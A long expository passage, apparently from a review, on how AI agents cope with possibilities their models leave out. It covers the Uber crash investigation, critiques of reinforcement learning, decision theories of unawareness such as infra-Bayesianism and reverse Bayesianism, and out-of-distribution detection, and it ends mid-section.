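At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved further into the lane and the plan no longer worked. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent violent stops for false alarms. After that, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

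NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It kept changing her label, which was evidence that none of the labels it was using fitted well, but each change erased the record of her steady movement across the road.

Uber's designers knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but their software did not include the possibility that a pedestrian might intend to cross mid-block. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting people who crossed mid-block, and their training covered it. The NTSB criticises Uber for failing to manage the risk.

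The crash had other causes besides the gap in the model. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent interference between the radars. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

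Uber later added crossing mid-block to the software's possible goals, made it keep an object's past positions when the label changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to Uber, a version from September 2018 would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. The new goal helps only with jaywalkers, but keeping past positions and braking promptly should also help with moving objects that nobody has thought to label.

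### What reinforcement learning assumes

Uber's engineers could add a missing goal once they knew what it was. Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard formalisms of reinforcement learning do not account for changes that nobody has foreseen. They mainly object to the assumption that the environment never changes, which implies that the policy that does best in training will also be the best one afterwards. Under that assumption, an agent gains nothing by preparing for anything else and may perform worse if it does.

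They also criticise the limited time horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per second, a reward 1,000 seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its value, or about 0.004 per cent. A robot trained this way gives almost no weight to a disaster 17 minutes ahead. Some algorithms maximise the long-run average reward instead, but their theory often assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Training is also usually split into episodes that each start afresh. A robot may then learn to save a second by straining its motors, because the wear disappears when the next episode begins.

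They also criticise the field for defining risk too narrowly. Most algorithms maximise average reward, and even risk measures such as CVaR cover only the variation present in training. Training a single agent also hides the danger of deploying many copies. Hundreds of self-driving cars with the same policy could all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

Reinforcement learning has versions that relax each of these assumptions, including the robust MDPs of the previous section. Lehman and colleagues reply that nearly all of them still require the researcher to specify numerically, in advance, how the world might differ. This seems right, and it suggests that some of the criticisms are more serious than others for unknown unknowns. A designer can lengthen the horizon, model motor wear or penalise variance without leaving the MDP framework, but none of these changes would add a wet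 floor to the robot's list of states.

### Could scale or meta-learning fill the gap?

One reply is that large neural networks trained on very broad data may handle new situations well even though no formalism requires it. Lehman and colleagues accept that this works surprisingly often. They object that a network usually responds to a new case with some blend of its responses to familiar ones, which can be the wrong policy. They imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness, and then finds an unknown species with measurements similar to those of edible ones. Blending past cases may lead the agent to eat the mushroom, whereas a sensible agent would leave it alone because the species is unfamiliar.

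However, the human writing used to train a model probably includes that advice. Lehman and colleagues concede that such models may absorb general lessons about the unknown from their training text, and that reasoning may help them. They doubt that this is enough, because an agent can reason carefully from a false premise, and its reasoning may fail in unfamiliar situations. Experiments are needed to find out how far scale helps. The paper dates from January 2025, and AI systems have improved so much since then that its examples of their failures are weak evidence about current systems. The point about incentives does not depend on those examples. If training rewards only performance on anticipated tasks, any wider robustness is a by-product.

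Meta-learning is a more direct reply. It trains an agent on many different tasks so that the agent learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Lehman and colleagues answer that researchers still choose the range of tasks. After enough training, the best strategy is to identify which familiar kind of task this is and apply the stored solution. An agent that learns to do this may never have needed to learn anything fundamentally new. This argument is about what the training requires, so it does not rule out that an agent trained on a wide enough range of tasks would pick up more general skills.

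In continual learning, the agent keeps updating after deployment. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* starts from the premise that the world is always larger than the agent. On that premise, an agent with limited capacity does best to keep adapting instead of converging to a fixed solution. But it can adapt only to what its observations and model allow it to distinguish, and it may encounter a fatal surprise before it has adapted.

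### What changes at each step

The table compares the steps of planning and learning in a closed and an open world, using the hospital robot for examples.

| Step | In a closed world | In an open world |
|---|---|---|
| State description | The list of states covers every situation that can arise. | Situations that differ in an unlisted way look the same, such as a dry corridor and a wet one. |
| Action set | The agent knows every action available to it. | A useful action may be missing, such as asking a porter to hold a door. |
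| Prediction | The probabilities cover everything that can happen, and data can correct them. | Unlisted outcomes get no probability. Belief may settle on the least bad candidate, or never settle. |
| Exploration | The agent can count what it has yet to try, as R-MAX does. | The agent cannot count what it has not listed, and its own choices may hide the evidence it needs. |
| Goal | The reward covers every effect that matters. | The reward omits some effects, such as blocking the way for a bed. |
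| Deciding when learning is finished | The agent can stop when its estimates are accurate enough. | High confidence is no proof of a good model, and something new may appear after years of routine. |

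## Can a theory of choice handle possibilities no one has thought of?

The standard theory of rational choice comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The theory describes a decision by listing the states the world might be in, the consequences that matter, and the options, each of which has a particular consequence in each state. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give an example based on Australian pest control in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth or keep uprooting the plants by hand.

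| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth ignores the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thrives, money wasted |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among such options satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising an expected utility:

Σ P(s) · u(consequence of the option in state s), with the sum over all states s

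P is a probability for each state and u is a utility for each consequence. Under the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms, the conservationist ignores any state in which the two options she is comparing have the same consequence. The probabilities follow from her preferences, so she does not need records of earlier moths. But she does need a table of states and options, and hers has no state in which the moth eats native plants and no option of spraying the cactus. The real moth eradicated the cactus, though some other introductions in Australia ended badly.

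### Small worlds

Savage thought the theory applied only in small worlds. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the restriction with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds. The proof suggests why, since it requires a preference between any two ways of attaching consequences to states. Even with ten states and five consequences, there are 5¹⁰ such ways, or nearly ten million.

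Milton Friedman worked with Savage in the 1940s, but he dropped the restriction when he claimed that people act as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. In *Radical uncertainty*, the British economist Kay (2016) recalls learning this view as a young academic and teaching it to students. He now mocks it by imagining Churchill being asked who would win the war and replying, "Britain, with probability 0.7". The joke doesn't refute Friedman's claim, which is only about how people act, because Churchill's decisions may well have fitted some probability of victory.

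Kay and Mervyn King make a better objection, which is that nobody could have given a probability to the invention of the wheel without already having thought of the wheel. This seems right for the wheel itself, but a prehistoric trader could still have bet that somebody would find a better way to move heavy loads. That vaguer event has a probability of sorts, although knowing it would not have given the trader a reason to start clearing roads.

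In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) takes a more modest view of the theory, in which people construct small worlds to reason about a problem. On this view, an expected-utility calculation is an argument by analogy that compares the problem to a gambler's position in a game of chance. The closer the comparison, the better the argument. For the hospital robot, the analogy works well for the lift but poorly for a corridor with hazards nobody has listed.

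### A place for "something else"

The trader's vague bet suggests a simple repair, which is to add a state called "something else" to every list. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. It lets an agent reserve some probability for surprises before it discovers any.

But nobody knows how much probability to hold back for the catch-all. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability, and others have pointed out that people usually judge a hypothesis by its content, which a catch-all lacks. The agent also needs a likelihood, the probability of its observations if the catch-all is true.

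Suppose a robot's wheels spin without moving it. The robot gives a combined probability of 0.95 to the causes on its list, such as a weak battery or a blocked path, and 0.05 to "something else". It then finds that the battery is full and the path looks clear, which would happen only 1 per cent of the time under the listed causes. Its conclusion now depends almost entirely on how likely that observation is under "something else", and nobody has a principled way to choose that number. If it is 1 per cent, the probability of "something else" stays at 5 per cent, but if it is 50 per cent, the probability rises to 0.025 / 0.0345, or 72 per cent.

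Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic doubt about whether an agent can define "something else" as everything missing from its list. To do so, the agent would need some grasp of the complete list, which it lacks. They accept a more modest version, which they call a subjective catch-all. It covers whatever the agent suspects it has left out, rather than every other way the world might be.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the full catch-all. Imagine someone who has been given a wrapped book, thinks it must be a novel or poetry, and has never heard of short stories. On de Canson's view, learning about short stories does not add anything to the space of possibilities. It splits a region that was there all along, in the same way as learning that a book of poems may be in verse or prose. This keeps ordinary Bayesian updating intact. It doesn't tell the robot what to do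 about something else, though, because the same catch-all covers hazards that call for slowing down and hazards that call for getting out of the way.

### Every computable world

Another response is to make the model class so large that almost nothing is missing. In Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, an agent considers every computer program that could generate its observations. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses this kind of prediction to choose actions.

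*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, an agent that assumes a coin with a fixed bias assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the next flip matching the run, just as the other side is about to appear. It makes this mistake forever. A Solomonoff agent would soon find the pattern, because a very short program generates the sequence.

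The guarantee is also strong. If the shortest program for the true world has 1,000 bits, its starting weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound for trusted experts in the previous section then limits the agent's total extra loss to about 1,000 bits, however long it runs. The agent doesn't need to discover the possibility of wet floors, because the class includes programs for worlds with wet floors from the start.

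No computer can run the method exactly. It would have to work out which programs eventually produce the observed data and which run forever without producing it, and no program can do this in every case. Restricting the class to programs of up to 50 bits still leaves about two quadrillion of them, many of which never stop.

The class also doesn't include the agent's own world. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, points out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that Solomonoff induction needs a device that solves this halting problem, but none of its programs describes a world containing such a device. Weaker agents have a similar difficulty, described in the previous section, because an exact model of their world would have to contain them.

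Even in simple games, an agent can have trouble modelling other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it. So if Bob learns well, his strategy may be one that Alice has ruled out. Finding a natural class that contains its own best learner is still an open problem.

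A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning may not require exact simulation. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell which function it is by asking for its value on one fully connected network. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that a learnable class containing an exact description of the real universe is extremely implausible. The objection therefore shows that a complex truth can be easy to identify once it is among the hypotheses a learner considers, but not that anyone can write down a set of hypotheses that includes it.

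### Choosing by the worst case

An agent can also do without a single probability for each event. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed axioms under which a person has a set C of probability distributions and chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected utility:

max over options of [ min over P in C of the expected utility under P ]

An agent that follows maxmin expected utility works out each option's expected utility under the worst probabilities it considers possible, then chooses the option that scores highest. Suppose a robot knows only that a fire door is locked on between 10 and 50 per cent of nights. Going through the door takes 3 minutes if it is open and 9 if it is locked, and a detour takes 5. The average trip through the door takes 3.6 minutes at the best rate and 6 at the worst, so a maxmin robot takes the detour. A Bayesian robot that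 thinks 10 and 50 per cent equally likely expects the door to take 4.8 minutes and tries it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a preference for hedging. Suppose someone knows only that between 30 and 70 per cent of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. A £10 bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of £3, but tossing a coin to choose the colour guarantees an even chance of winning, worth £5. Savage's axioms rule out strictly preferring the coin toss to both bets.

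Maxmin deals with ambiguity about how likely the listed states are, because the set C contains distributions over those states, but it doesn't add missing states such as the wet floor. Pessimistic Bayesian agents start with the same limitation.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Appel, uses sets of probability distributions to describe the world only in part. Diffractor gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is a 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution that obeys this rule, however complicated the remaining bits are. An agent can learn and use the rule without a correct model of the whole sequence.

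Gelb shows how this can help against a clever opponent. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and chooses which to ask. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with his answers, expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega can predict his answers and always asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only when he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a hypothesis that allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Her expected gain from any bet is negative in the worst case, so she declines to bet.

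Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turn this into a theory of learning. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions over outcomes to every action, and in each round nature may pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. Nature's choices can change over time and depend on what the agent has done before. For a robot working among people, they suggest ordinary probabilities for how objects move and sets of probabilities for how people behave. Over T rounds,

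regret = T · V − (the agent's expected total reward)

where V is the best worst-case reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis.

Suppose the ramp earns the hospital robot 4 points a trip, and the true hypothesis allows the corridor's average to be anywhere from 3 to 6, without specifying why. V is then 4, the value of the ramp. The hypothesis remains true on wet evenings as long as the corridor's average doesn't fall below 3, so the robot can protect itself before anyone discovers wet floors. But if a slip can break the robot and lose it 50 points, the hypothesis may be false. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing. The standard is also low, because a robot that always takes the ramp has zero regret even if the corridor would have earned 6 points on every dry day.

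So the class must still satisfy a much weaker form of realizability. It must contain a true partial description of the world, but not a complete one. The agent must also be able to observe the outcomes and know the reward for each.

Diffractor uses a game to show that updating takes more care here than in ordinary Bayesian learning. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then calls "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 point if its call matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In the other, the agent earns half a point whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it calls. When the coin lands heads, it earns 1 point for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

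Before the toss, the best plan is to call "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of 0.5. Calling correctly every time guarantees only 0.25. Once the coin shows heads, a naive agent has no reason to prefer either call, because both could earn 0. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by storing, for each environment, the value it expected from the branch that did not happen, which is 0.5 in the matching environment and 0.25 in the other. When it adds these values back, calling "tails" is still better.

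In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents, though only on repeated choices with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

The regret theorems apply to more cases. Appel and Kosoy proved that in robust MDPs played in episodes, regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, whereas the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring other factors. Regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy did not find a computationally efficient algorithm.

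Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026 for a simpler problem with no changing state. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations that satisfy a technical condition. The learner keeps a record of which combinations of action and average outcome it has found possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, but discounts the threat from outcomes unlike any it has seen. It repeats the best-scoring action until the average outcome no longer fits the record, then expands the record and chooses again. It expands the record only about log T times.

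The method combines optimism about which hypothesis is true with pessimism about what nature will do within it. Its regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak had reached a bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle.

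### Why a fixed list leaves no room for unawareness

The wet-floor example works because the agent can ignore the cause and still bound the damage. Economists have also tried to describe unawareness itself. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that this is impossible with a single fixed list of states and four natural-looking assumptions:

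- An agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing.
- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- An agent knows that some state on the list is the true one.

Suppose the robot is unaware of the wet floor, and call this unawareness U. The third assumption implies that the robot is unaware of U, so the first implies that it does not know that it does not know U. But the second assumption implies that the robot does not know U in any state. An event in this kind of model is the set of states where it holds, so "the robot does not know U" is the same event as "some state on the list is true". The fourth assumption implies that the robot knows this event, so it knows that it does not know U, which contradicts what followed from the first assumption.

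Dropping the fourth assumption does not help much. If agents still know whatever follows from what they know, an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing at all. Later theories avoid this problem by giving the agent its own, smaller state space, which can grow.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for what happens to an agent's beliefs when the space grows. Karni and Vierø consider discoveries of new actions, new consequences, and new links between the two. The rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

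P(A) / P(B) before the discovery = P(A) / P(B) after it

Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of snow gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4. A traveller then describes snow, and the forecaster gives it 0.2. The other 0.8 is split between rain and sun in the old proportions, so rain gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and sun gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the forecaster later learns that it will not snow, ordinary conditioning restores 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule of keeping the old proportions is called reverse Bayesianism.

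The rule saves work because the forecaster's choice between plans whose outcomes differ only when it rains or is sunny stays the same. It doesn't determine the 0.2, and it gives no guidance before the traveller arrives.

### When the old odds should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails whenever a discovery bears on the old possibilities. Suppose Anna sees her partner, who claimed to be working late, enter her best friend's house. She thinks an affair much more likely than ordinary friendship. Then someone suggests that the two are planning her a surprise party, which had not occurred to her. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before, and the change is not irrational. The discovery of special relativity also changed physicists' relative confidence in old claims about the speed of light.

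Defenders of the rule reply that Anna makes two changes. She first adds the party to her list of possibilities while keeping the old odds, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since she gets no new evidence between the two. Another reply is that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once parties are on the list. This would save the rule, but the rule would then apply to very few cases.

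Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that is harder to explain away. A guest hears singing in the shower of a flat and thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest has thought of. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin and assumes that the tails side shows a lion. Then the person learns that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in both cases, sensible beliefs look like this:

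| Case | Old possibility | Old possibility | New possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | Another tenant: 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads: 0.5 | Tails with a lion: 0.3 | Tails with Stonehenge: 0.2 |

The guest should keep the odds between the landlord and Bob, and let the probability that a tenant is singing rise to 0.6. The person with the coin should keep the odds between heads and tails, because the engraving doesn't affect how the coin lands. Yet the starting beliefs have the same form, with 0.5 for each possibility and two names for one of them ("Bob" and "a tenant", "lion" and "tails"). A rule that uses only the old probabilities cannot give both answers. Reverse Bayesianism gives the new possibility a probability of zero in both cases if it is applied to all the old propositions at once.

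Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they are not conscious of. For example, a guest who knows the flat well would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would hardly be surprised. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the cases show that an agent has to revise its space of possibilities before a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can extend its probabilities to the new space. This seems a reasonable way to save the rule, but it moves much of the difficulty into the first step. For a software agent, that step would probably need causal knowledge, such as the fact that engravings do not affect coin tosses.

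### Expecting a discovery

An agent may be able to predict that it will discover something, but not what. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to such agents. These agents have a probability of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for them, even though they cannot describe the consequences and there may be none. Simon Grant and John Quiggin have suggested basing the probability on how often the agent's awareness has proved incomplete in the past.

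If something unlisted happened to the robot on 3 of its last 100 nights, it might put the probability of a surprise tonight at 3 per cent. If it values such a surprise at −20 points on average, the expected value of the night's work falls by 0.6 points. The robot could therefore have a reason to avoid a newly opened wing, where surprises are probably more common, or to keep some battery in reserve. In the MDPs with unawareness studied by Halpern, Rong and Saxena, an agent can also spend time looking for actions it does not yet know about.

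The robot cannot work out from the estimate whether tonight's surprise will require slowing down, backing away or fetching a porter. It can compare those responses only after it has discovered wet floors and added them to its model.

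## How can an agent tell that its model no longer fits?

An agent has no reason to look for a missing variable until it notices that something is wrong. Its own uncertainty is the obvious warning sign, but it doesn't catch every unknown input. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually gives each category a probability, and its designers can make it reject any input for which no category's probability is high. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) points out that "uncertain is not unknown". The classifier may give an unknown input a high probability of belonging to one of its categories, and it will then accept that input.

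Suppose the hospital robot's vision system has learned only to tell beds from wheelchairs, mainly by length. It will confidently label a long linen trolley a bed. Its probabilities for "bed" and "wheelchair" have to add up to one, so they measure which of the two is more likely, not whether the object is either. A classifier can also be unsure about things it has learned to recognise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers are much less certain than usual about ordinary photographs that show several familiar things at once.

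### Leaves, twigs and letters

Dietterich's group ran into this problem when they trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of insects from photographs. Scientists judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them. The system was about 90 per cent accurate on those 54 groups, but a net dragged through a real stream also picks up leaves, twigs and other species. The training method had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each group, so the system classified every twig as an insect.

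The group then tried rejecting cases in which the classifier had low confidence. When the group set the cut-off so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 per cent of the known insects and accepted more than 20 per cent of the novel objects, which Dietterich considered unacceptable.

An alternative is to put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how unusual each input x is compared with the training data, and rejects x if the score A(x) is above a threshold τ. A simple score is the distance to the nearest training example. If a floor sensor's training readings ranged from 40 to 60, a reading of 85 would score 25.

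Dietterich's group tested a detector called an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores an example by how few splits it takes to separate it from the rest. They trained it on the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. It did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Detectors have improved since these two experiments, which are both about a decade old or older, but lowering τ to catch more novel inputs still means rejecting more familiar ones.

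### A threshold with a guarantee

A designer who wants a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can set τ at the score that 5 per cent of known items exceed. Limiting the share of novel items that the detector misses is harder, since the designer has no labelled examples of them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, set such a limit using a second, unlabelled sample that contains some novel items. In the insect example, that sample could be the unsorted contents of a net.

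Let α be the share of novel items in the raw sample. Let F₀(x), F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the fractions of known items, novel items and the raw mixture that score x or less. Then

F_m(x) = (1 − α) · F₀(x) + α · F_a(x)

and therefore

F_a(x) = [ F_m(x) − (1 − α) · F₀(x) ] / α

Suppose a tenth of the raw sample is novel, and 90 per cent of the known items and 82 per cent of the raw sample score 5 or less. Then F_a(5) = (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.1, so a threshold of 5 would miss 10 per cent of the novel items. The algorithm picks the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

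The estimate is noisy, and dividing by a small α magnifies the noise. Liu and colleagues proved that the detector will catch at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of novel items, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains n independent items and

n > ½ · ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

If q, ε and δ are all 0.05 and a tenth of the raw sample is novel, each sample needs about 315,000 items to guarantee that the detector catches 90 per cent of novel items. If only 1 per cent is novel, each needs about 35 million. The bound is loose. In one test on artificial data, the detector used samples of 10,000 items and achieved a detection rate that the formula would have required about 862,000 items to guarantee.

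The designer also has to know α, or at least an upper bound on it. An overestimate keeps the guarantee valid as long as novel items tend to score higher than known ones, but it can cause many more false alarms. On six standard datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent when the algorithm had the correct α. Overestimating α by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points and the detection rate by 1 to 5 points.

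In general, the data do not determine the share α. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) reports that under reasonable assumptions a designer can calculate a value that is very probably below the true share. The guarantee requires a value above it, so the designer has to get one from knowledge of the subject or by having people check part of the sample by hand.

The theorem also assumes that future novel items will come from the same distribution as those in the raw sample. This is reasonable for streams, where the same unlisted species probably turn up every year. Liu and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when an adversary can invent new items to evade the detector. It also fails for the first wet floor in a hospital, because a raw sample from dry corridors contains no wet floors.

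### When detection cannot be learned

Without a raw sample, the detector must learn from known items alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Out-of-distribution inputs are those that come from a different source than the training data. Detection is learnable if a single method's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, for every combination of known and novel sources under consideration.

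One obstacle to detection is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can look the same. Suppose a dry floor and a wet floor sometimes produce the same camera image. The detector should accept the image if the floor is dry and reject it if the floor is wet, so the best compromise depends on how often floors are wet, which can't be learned from training images of dry floors. The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that such overlap generally makes detection unlearnable. It also proves that detection can be unlearnable without overlap if the detector comes from a class of limited complexity, as most neural networks do.

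Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that lifting the limit on complexity doesn't help, even if the learner can take as many examples as it likes. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and novel inputs might lie in any of them. But detection becomes learnable under some further assumptions:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
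|---|---|
| None | No |
| Novel inputs are more than a fixed distance from known ones | Yes |
| The known or the novel inputs have a sufficiently smooth distribution | Yes |
| The known inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and the known inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it takes |

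In the second case, the learner accepts an input only if it lies within the fixed distance, d, of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the known region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have convenient properties like these. However, the designer has to assume a value of d for novel inputs that nobody has seen, and also has to choose how to measure distance. A wet floor may differ greatly from a dry one in friction but look similar in a photograph. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

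### What neural networks overlook

A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that help it separate the categories it was trained on. One way to detect novelty is to measure distances between these features. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) reports a test with 80 known categories of photograph and 20 novel ones. Each method's score was the chance that it would give a random novel image a higher anomaly score than a random known one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two distance-based methods scored 0.51 and 0.44. Another method, which takes the network's highest raw score for any category and treats a low value as a sign of novelty, scored 0.72. With more careful training, the same method scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on other benchmarks.

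According to Dietterich, such networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features. A network trained without elephants has no feature for a trunk, but an elephant's head still looks novel because it activates few of the features the network does have. This approach can miss a new feature when the familiar ones are also present. A network trained on elephants would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it has no feature for the wings. A wet corridor presents the same problem, since all the usual doors and walls are there and only the sheen is new. The approach may also treat a familiar object as novel if something partly hides it.

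Newer networks still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, setting the thresholds so that each accepted 95 per cent of known images. On average, the methods based on uncertainty missed more than 60 per cent of the novel ones. A language model that judged with 96 per cent accuracy whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 90 per cent of the examples from two other datasets. They also examined the usual remedies:

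- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** More training data makes these models agree, so the method got worse at detecting novelty as the data grew.
- **Adding a category for "anything else".** With cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else", a classifier of keyboards and porcupines spotted bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be uncertain about unusual images.** This improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered images.
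- **Using larger models and more data.** This helped slowly. On a hard test, even a detector trained on labelled examples of both kinds left an error of more than 5 per cent with the features of the largest model, and the practical methods did worse.

Larger models may help more than that last figure suggests. Dietterich argues that a model trained on nearly everything people have recorded can represent almost everything people know about. A one-wheeled electric board might be new to a car's software, but such a model would probably have the features to distinguish it from a bicycle. But *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models, and all of them did significantly worse on its hardest unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Some scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

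It is also difficult to predict how much a change will reduce a model's accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy on 29 altered datasets. The methods worked for artificial corruptions but not for complex natural changes.

### Watching a stream of observations

One observation may show very little, but evidence builds up over many. In the coin example, the agent became 99.9 per cent sure of a false candidate, a 0.6 probability of heads, after a fair coin landed heads 50 times in 100. That candidate predicts 60 heads with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9, so the observed count is about two standard deviations too low. If the candidate were true, a count of 50 or fewer would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

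The agent can run this check without having thought of a better candidate, but the check takes time. Five heads in ten flips would be only 0.65 standard deviations below the prediction. If half the flips keep coming up heads, the gap in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of flips and reaches three after about 216 flips.

An agent can use change-point detection to detect when a stream of data starts coming from a different distribution. In the standard approach Dietterich describes, the agent compares its latest k observations with the k before them and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A larger k lets the agent detect smaller changes, but up to k steps late. If the robot uses a corridor 20 times a night and k is 100, it needs five nights to collect k observations. That may be quick enough to notice worn wheels or a new carpet, but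 it is too slow for a mopped floor, which dries long before then.

### Checking the agent's own predictions

An agent that predicts the results of its actions can notice a problem sooner. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used agents that had learned a world model, a neural network that predicts what they will observe next. Designers usually discard this network after training. Domberg and Schildbach kept it running and had it predict 16 steps ahead. Once those steps had passed, they calculated

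error = (1/16) · Σ | predicted observation − actual observation |

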